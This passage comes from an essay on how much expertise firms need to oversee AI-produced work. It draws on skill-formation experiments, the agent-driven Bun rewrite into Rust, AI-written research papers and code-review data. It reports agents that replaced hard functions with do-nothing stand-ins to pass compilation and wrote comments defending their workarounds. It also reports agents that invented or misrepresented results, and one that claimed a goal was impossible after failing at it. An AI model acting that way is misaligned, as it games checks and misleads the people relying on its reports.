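Participants took the quiz right after the tasks, so it can't show what they remembered a month later. A summary by Anthropic, the AI company where Tamkin works, describes them as mostly junior, but more than half had been coding for at least seven years. They were new to the library but not to programming, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether a beginner who relies on AI will become a competent programmer. Anthropic sells AI coding tools, so it had little reason to exaggerate the harm.

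### Asking for answers and asking for explanations

Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of how people in the AI group had worked and sorted them into six patterns.

| How they used the AI | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions until they understood it | 2 | 86% | 24 minutes |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 68% | 24 minutes |
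| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 minutes |
| Had it write everything | 4 | 39% | 19.5 minutes |
| Started with questions, then had it write everything | 4 | 35% | 22 minutes |
| Repeatedly had it find and fix errors | 4 | 24% | 31 minutes |

The people who asked only about concepts scored about as well on the quiz as the group without AI. Those who had the AI fix their errors were the slowest and scored the worst on the quiz. But the groups are tiny. People also chose how to work, so those who asked for explanations may already have been more able or more curious programmers.

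A larger set of experiments has the same weakness. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised trials with 1,222 people. In the second, with 585 people after exclusions, participants solved fraction problems for about ten minutes, some with an AI assistant that had the answers. The researchers then took the assistant away without warning and set three more problems. The AI group solved 71 per cent of these and the control group 77 per cent.

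The loss was concentrated among the people who said they had mostly asked for answers. They solved 65 per cent, while those who had asked for hints solved 76 per cent. People who had the assistant but never used it solved 89 per cent, well above the control group, who had also worked without help. This suggests that keener people chose to rely on the AI less, which would explain part of the difference between asking for answers and asking for hints.

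These adults already knew fractions and could not have forgotten them in ten minutes. They were also paid the same whether or not they answered correctly, and in the first trial the AI group skipped nearly twice as many of the final problems. The trials are therefore better evidence that AI reduces people's effort afterwards than that it reduces their ability. A professional who has to sign off the work might try harder.

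Wu, Yao and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in a logical reasoning task. Heavy users of AI did worse than comparable people who used none, while light users did about as well. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) says that in controlled experiments AI can improve people's performance while they use it but leave their later unaided ability unchanged or lower, and that the outcome depends heavily on how they interact with it. An OECD synthesis cited in *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) reports that the gains in several studies disappeared once people lost access to the AI.

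### Noticing the AI's mistakes

Most of these studies measure whether people can do a task without AI. Far fewer researchers have tested whether people can find errors in work that AI has done. *"Cognitive surrender" leads AI users to abandon logical thinking, research finds*, an Ars Technica article, describes experiments in which 1,372 people saw AI answers that were sometimes wrong. They accepted the faulty reasoning 73.2 per cent of the time and overruled it 19.7 per cent.

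This poor record of checking doesn't show that anyone had lost a skill, because a person may know enough to catch an error and not bother to look. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, distinguish a reviewer who defers to a tool from one whose competence has declined. They cite earlier research in which even experts missed problems that an automated aid had failed to flag, and training did not prevent this. So errors can get through even when a firm's staff keep their skills.

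A firm could test whether its reviewers defer to the AI or lack the skill to check it by giving them similar faulty work with and without the AI's recommendation. Reviewers who miss the errors only when the AI has approved the work are deferring to it, while those who miss them both times lack the skill or are careless.

Surveys are harder to interpret. *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026) surveyed people in three waves and found that their confidence that they could verify answers to difficult problems fell from 85.7 to 68.1 per cent. The study treats this as a sign of lost skill, but the participants may have started out overconfident and then learned how hard it is to tell when AI is wrong, which would make them better checkers.

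Programmers in *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026) reported that when they worked with AI, they read less documentation, talked through fewer problems with colleagues and stepped through code line by line less often. They also said they lost track more often of what their code was supposed to do, but found and fixed bugs about as much as before. If they now debug by asking the AI, they are working like the people who scored lowest on Shen and Tamkin's quiz, but the survey did not test their knowledge.

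### From one person's skill to a firm's knowledge

Of the three ways a firm could lose the ability to check AI's work, the best supported is that newcomers fail to learn, although the experiments lasted hours at most. The evidence that experts lose their skills through using AI consists of one disputed study and some support from older kinds of automation. None of these studies covers hiring, because they all observed people who already had the work. Employment records can show whether firms are hiring fewer juniors, but not whether AI is the reason or what the juniors they didn't hire would have learned. Any damage to a firm's knowledge might not appear until its current experts retire.

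A firm is also more likely to notice when an expert's skill declines than when a newcomer never acquires the skill. *AI as Teammate* (2026) points out that the expert's decline is visible because earlier assessments showed competence. For the newcomer, there is no earlier record of the skill to compare against.

The 1999 survey of Japanese suppliers suggested that carmakers also know less about design work they hand over, and an engineer at one carmaker thought the knowledge took a few years to fade. If people lose knowledge of the work they hand to AI just as slowly, hour-long experiments and field studies of a few months will miss most of the loss.

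The carmaker survey also measured what a company's engineers collectively knew about a part, while the AI studies test people one at a time. Company knowledge and individual skill can change in different directions. If most programmers at a software firm have stopped reading code closely, five who still read it very well may be enough, provided they see the changes that matter. At another firm, every programmer may have kept their skills, but no one has understood the payment system since its author left. Fiat found that skilled people also have to be working on the right project.

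A firm also decides how much practice its people get. Gan and Gan argue that it has less reason to pay for practice as automated checks improve. Some regulators therefore require a minimum. In the United States, a licensed reactor operator has to work at least seven eight-hour or five twelve-hour shifts every quarter to stay active, and an airline pilot must have made three take-offs and landings in the previous 90 days. Among 126 airline pilots in a study that Gan and Gan cite, recent practice was a better predictor than total experience of how well they flew an approach by hand.

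Encouraging people to practise is not enough if nobody tracks whether they do. The Federal Aviation Administration urged airlines in 2013 to let pilots fly by hand more often, but three years later government auditors found that the agency could not tell how often they did. A software firm that asked its programmers to keep writing some code themselves would have the same problem unless it recorded how much they wrote and sometimes tested them without AI.

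## How much must a firm understand to oversee work done by AI?

A firm that hands work to AI depends on it for capacity if its own staff could have done the work given time, and for knowledge if they could not. Several cases from 2026 show what the people supervising AI knew and how they used that knowledge. None of them compares well-informed supervisors with badly informed ones, as Takeishi's survey did for carmakers, so the claim that a buyer's knowledge improves what AI produces is still an inference from manufacturing.

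### Translating Bun

Sumner (2026), in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, describes a job that depended on AI for capacity. Sumner himself wrote the first version of Bun, a program that runs and packages JavaScript software, in about a year. He used Zig, a programming language in which programmers have to release memory themselves when a program has finished with it. Mistakes in doing this kept causing leaks and crashes. Another language, Rust, prevents many of these mistakes, but he thought three engineers who knew Bun well would need about a year to translate its 535,496 lines. In May 2026, AI agents translated them in 11 days under his supervision.

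Before the agents translated anything, he spent about three hours working out with the AI how each common pattern in the Zig code should look in Rust. The AI wrote the results up as a guide, and he tried the method on three files before using it on all 1,448. For each file, one agent wrote the translation, two others looked for faults in it, and a fourth applied the corrections. At the peak, about 64 agents worked at once.

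He corrected the agents' instructions more than their code. For example, when he asked them to get the code to compile (turn into something a computer can run), they got rid of the error messages by replacing difficult functions with stand-ins that did nothing. The agents also wrote long comments defending their workarounds, so he told the reviewing agents to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph to justify it.

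Much of his confidence came from Bun's tests. They check what Bun does, regardless of the language it is written in, so the same tests could run on the old and new versions. On one Linux system, about 60,000 tests made nearly 1.4 million checks. He made sure the tests were really running, and accepted the translation only when all of them passed on all six types of computer. He also read a lot of the Rust code side by side with the Zig code, and checked whether the reviewing agents were catching real differences.

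The translation introduced 19 known faults, which the team has since fixed. Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025 and makes the AI he used, so he had good reason to present the project as a success. But the programmer and blogger Willison (2026) found the names of 563 Rust source files in a copy of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. This confirms that the new version is in wide use, though not that it works well.

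Like the Japanese carmaker in Fine and Whitney's half-shaft case, Sumner relied on demanding tests but also knew how to do the work. His project therefore can't show whether the tests would have been enough for someone without that knowledge. A translated program is also unusually easy to check, because any question about what it should do can be settled by looking at the original.

### Two research papers

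In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents work with no old version to copy. They gave the agents central questions from two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet published. One question was about the personalities a language model can adopt and how to control them. The other was how to detect a change in the character of the data going into a certain kind of model.

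For each question, the agents had six days, $3,000 worth of AI use and extra computing power. They reviewed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments and solved nearly all the technical problems without help. Researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the results as if they had been submitted to the conference. They gave one paper 2 out of 6 and the other 1, both of which mean rejection.

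These authors depended on AI only for capacity, because they had already worked on the questions for months. Viet Nguyen objected that the agent had tried a few signals from inside the model, found none that worked, and concluded that none existed. He also recognised how much of its paper repeated earlier research. David Africa, who marked the other paper, thought the agent had hand-picked the personality traits it studied and that one of its measures might be circular.

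Someone could probably have rejected these papers without spending months on the questions. Both were hard to read and longer than the conference allows, and the experiment's own AI reviewer rejected them too. The authors' knowledge mattered more for telling which faults were fatal. The AI reviews mentioned many of the same faults but mixed them with minor ones, and the agents responded by adding caveats instead of rethinking the research.

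After its first attempts to design a detector failed, one AI agent wrote a paper arguing that such a detector could not exist. The paper could have badly misled a firm that depended on AI for knowledge. A manager with no specialist to consult might have cancelled the project.

Two papers are a small sample. The people marking them knew that AI had written them and may have preferred their own approach. Some of the researchers were known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself rapidly. A different AI system made similar mistakes on one of the questions, but Kirgis and colleagues have not yet tested newer models, which may do better.

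Reviewers in roughly the right field can still disagree about the quality of such work. Kirgis and colleagues cite experiments from 2014 and 2021 in which two NeurIPS committees judged the same papers and reached different decisions on roughly a quarter of them. A firm should probably expect similar disagreement when its staff judge borderline research by AI.

### Twice as much code to review

Most work that firms give to AI comes in smaller pieces, but in large numbers. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at a software company. A pull request is a proposed change to the code, which a colleague normally reviews before it goes in. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a target of doubling pull requests per engineer within a year.

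| Measure | Early level | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Pull requests with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
| Pull requests with an AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

The company reached its target, and by the end it labelled about 90 per cent of pull requests as AI-written. But it had three times as many changes to review and only one and a half times as many reviewers.

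The typical reviewer commented on about three changes a month throughout, while the number approved without comment roughly doubled. An approval without a comment doesn't prove that nobody read the change, because good code may not need one. But in NASA's terms, reviewers probably had less insight into what they were approving, although they kept their oversight because they could still reject a change.

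The share of changes that the company reversed did not rise. After an AI-written change went in, its author was no more likely to propose a bug fix than a new feature. In their study, He and colleagues see this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but point out that these measures miss hidden defects and code that has become hard to maintain. The company may also still be benefiting from what its programmers learned before AI wrote most of the code. One of Takeishi's carmakers benefited from earlier knowledge in its first years of outsourcing, though this is only an analogy.

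Code review also teaches colleagues about one another's code. If fewer people look closely at each change, a firm that at first depended on AI for capacity may come to depend on it for knowledge, as American electronics companies did with their Japanese suppliers. This is also an inference, because He and colleagues did not test what the developers knew.

Research on other projects also shows reviewers under strain. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people needed 11.8 per cent more rounds of review for AI-written code than for human-written code. At the company with the target, AI-written changes needed about as many rounds as human-written ones but took about 20 per cent longer to get from their first human review to acceptance. The paper also cites a study in which many AI-written changes received no review, and people often steered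 the agent instead of checking its code independently.

### When can a check replace understanding?

The strongest check is a mathematical proof that a computer verifies. Someone writes a statement and its proof in the language of a program such as Lean, which accepts the proof only if every step follows from the rules of logic. A firm could therefore trust a very long proof from an AI even if nobody on its staff could follow it.

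The firm would still need someone who understood the statement being proved. Suppose a company wants proof that an AI-written program sorts its invoices by date, and the statement requires only that the output be in date order. A program that always returns an empty list would pass, because an empty list is never out of order. The statement also has to require the output to contain the same invoices as the input. Lean can't supply that condition, because nothing in the statement shows what the company wanted.

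Rust gives Bun a narrower guarantee of this kind. In most Rust code, the compiler prevents a program from using memory it has already released. About 4 per cent of Bun's new code is in blocks marked "unsafe", where programmers have to prevent this themselves. Bun needs these blocks mostly because it relies on components in other languages. Because the blocks are marked, its engineers know where to concentrate when they look for this type of mistake.

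Tests are weaker because they cover only the cases someone thought of. One of Bun's 19 faults arose because a Zig command and a Rust command look alike but behave differently. The Zig command always runs the instruction inside it, but the Rust one leaves that instruction out of the version users get, so the fault didn't appear in the version developers use to find bugs. Another fault came from a temporary value that an agent had left in the code. It lowered the limit on long file names Bun could store from 8.4 million to about 270,000, which was too few for some real projects.

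Good work can also fail a test. One of Bun's tests gives it a file nested 25,000 levels deep and passes only if Bun reports an error. The Rust version used less memory for such files and read the file successfully, so it failed the test. Someone who doesn't know why the test exists could easily mistake this improvement for a fault.

Checking can replace most of the understanding a firm would otherwise need when the firm can say in advance what the right result is and examine everything that matters about it. Bun came close to this because it had an old version and a huge set of tests to check against. The research questions did not, because much of the work was deciding what to try next. Most business tasks fall somewhere between these two cases.

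### Can AI do the checking?

A firm would need far fewer experts if AI could check AI's work. Bun's reviewing agents saw only the changed code, not the reasoning behind it, and had instructions to assume it was wrong. In one case, the new code passed some memory to another component to release later, but Rust would have released the same memory first. The code compiled and looked plausible, but a reviewing agent explained the error.

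This shows that AI reviewers can find subtle faults, but Sumner does not say what share of the faults they found or how many false alarms they raised. The reviewing agents, the tests and Sumner himself all missed the 19 known faults.

The reviewers were Claude agents, like the agents whose work they checked, so they may have had the same blind spots. If two reviewers each miss one fault in ten and their mistakes are unrelated, only one fault in a hundred will get past both. If they always miss the same faults, one in ten will get past both, the same as with a single reviewer.

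Real reviewers probably fall between these extremes. A firm can find out where by planting known faults in some changes and counting how many each reviewer misses and how many they all miss. It should do the same before letting a cheap, weak model check a stronger one. A weak model might be good at detecting that an invoice doesn't add up, yet miss a flaw in the design of the billing program.

The agents in the NeurIPS experiment consulted several AI reviewers and gave too much weight to the one that recommended accepting early drafts, though the others were much more critical. A firm that buys several cheap reviews therefore still needs someone who can decide which to trust.

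The experiment's built-in reviewer never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds of revision. But Kirgis and colleagues can't say whether it recognised bad research or would have rejected any paper, because neither agent produced a good one for comparison. AI did better at catching false reports. In five instances an agent invented or misrepresented results, and the agent coordinating the work caught all five. The coordinating agent had instructions to double-check, and comparing a report with an experiment's records is presumably easier than judging whether the experiment was worth doing.

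### A billing program and the nine skills

Fine and Whitney's list of buyer's skills can show what a firm would need for an ordinary business task. Suppose a company that sells subscriptions has AI agents maintain its billing program. The company wants customers who upgrade mid-month to pay the higher price only for the remaining days.

| Skill | What the company's staff would do | Example from the 2026 cases |
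|---|---|---|
| 1. Identify qualified bidders | Try several AI systems on old changes whose correct results they know | Kirgis and colleagues chose an AI system after trial runs |
| 2. Write a competent specification | Say what happens if a customer upgrades twice or has a discount | Sumner's translation guide |
| 3. Evaluate bids | Compare the agents' plans before any code exists | Sumner's trial on three files comes closest |
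| 4. Verify that the item meets the specification | Recalculate old invoices and work out some new ones by hand | Bun's tests |
| 5. Improve a bid | Notice that a plan stores prices in two places, which may come to disagree | None |
| 6. Help the supplier technically | Explain why the program rounds tax on each line of the invoice | Sumner's rules against bad workarounds |
| 7. Help the supplier operationally | Give groups of agents separate copies of the code | Sumner did this after agents disrupted one another's work |
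| 8. Improve the item after receiving it | Correct a faulty rule without waiting for the AI | None |
| 9. Make the item in-house | Write the whole change without AI | None, although Sumner had written the first version of Bun |

The examples show which skills people used, but they don't show that the work would have failed without them. The rest of the table applies ideas from manufacturing to AI, and nobody measured whether companies with more of these skills got better software.

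Of the four minimum skills, writing the specification probably takes the most knowledge of the business. An agent can ask what to do about refunds, but someone needs enough architectural knowledge of the company to know that a refund also affects the tax return and the salesperson's commission. Old invoices can show whether the change has disturbed anything it should have left alone, but not whether the new rule is right. To check the rule, someone has to calculate what a few customers should pay and compare those amounts with the system's results.

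The firm also has to decide how much to leave to the AI. According to Fine and Whitney, Toyota gave unfamiliar suppliers detailed drawings and specifications but gave trusted ones a range of design goals. A firm could likewise give an AI detailed instructions at first and relax them if the results were good. But an AI company can replace its model overnight, while a supplier's engineers change gradually. The firm would have to repeat some of its trials after the model was replaced.

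The ninth skill is the hardest to justify. If several companies sell AI that can maintain the program, the company may never need to write a change without AI. The half-shaft case suggests that people who can make a thing write better tests for it, but the company's staff may learn enough by reading code and investigating faults. The company could also save its experts for the changes that need them, such as changes to a billing rule, where a mistake may overcharge thousands of customers, rather than to a help page, where a mistake usually does little harm.

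### Does AI call for more knowledge or less?

One argument for keeping more knowledge is that AI improves fast and unevenly. Before the NeurIPS experiment, Kirgis and colleagues asked collaborators who worked on AI research and policy to predict the results. Nine of the 11 who answered one question expected the agents to get stuck on technical errors they couldn't resolve, but the agents resolved all but one of them. The same agents made poor decisions about which experiments to run. If specialists misjudge what AI can do, a manager should not assume that a system that writes excellent code will also make good decisions about what to build.

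Research on manufacturing supports this argument indirectly. Brusoni and colleagues and Takeishi both linked a buyer's need for knowledge to new or unevenly advancing technology, but neither studied a supplier whose product changes as fast as AI. During the study by He and colleagues, three new generations of model came out within six months, and the researchers could not separate the effects of the new models from those of the developers' growing use of AI. A company's knowledge of its own billing rules should therefore stay useful longer than its knowledge of how one model behaves, which may quickly lose its value.

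Fast change can also make it wasteful to keep certain experts. Sumner writes that until recently a project like Bun could not realistically change its programming language, but AI made the change in 11 days for around $165,000. A firm that can reverse its technical choices so cheaply has less need for people who get every choice right the first time. The change would have cost much more, though, if Bun's team had first had to write the tests.

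Another argument for keeping less knowledge is that AI will explain its work as often as anyone asks, whereas a human supplier may be too busy or may want to protect its secrets. An AI tutor might also make it easier for a company to return to an activity it had given up. If so, the company could let some knowledge lapse and relearn it when needed, as long as it didn't need the knowledge in an emergency.

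But an explanation can make bad work look better, as the long comments in Bun's code did. Africa complained that heavy hedging in the agent's research paper often obscured what the agent had done. Explanations are most useful when the reader can test them. If an AI says that an invoice went up by three euros because the customer upgraded ten days before the end of the month, a clerk can check the arithmetic. But checking a claim that no other program depends on the old price list requires someone who knows which programs to look at.
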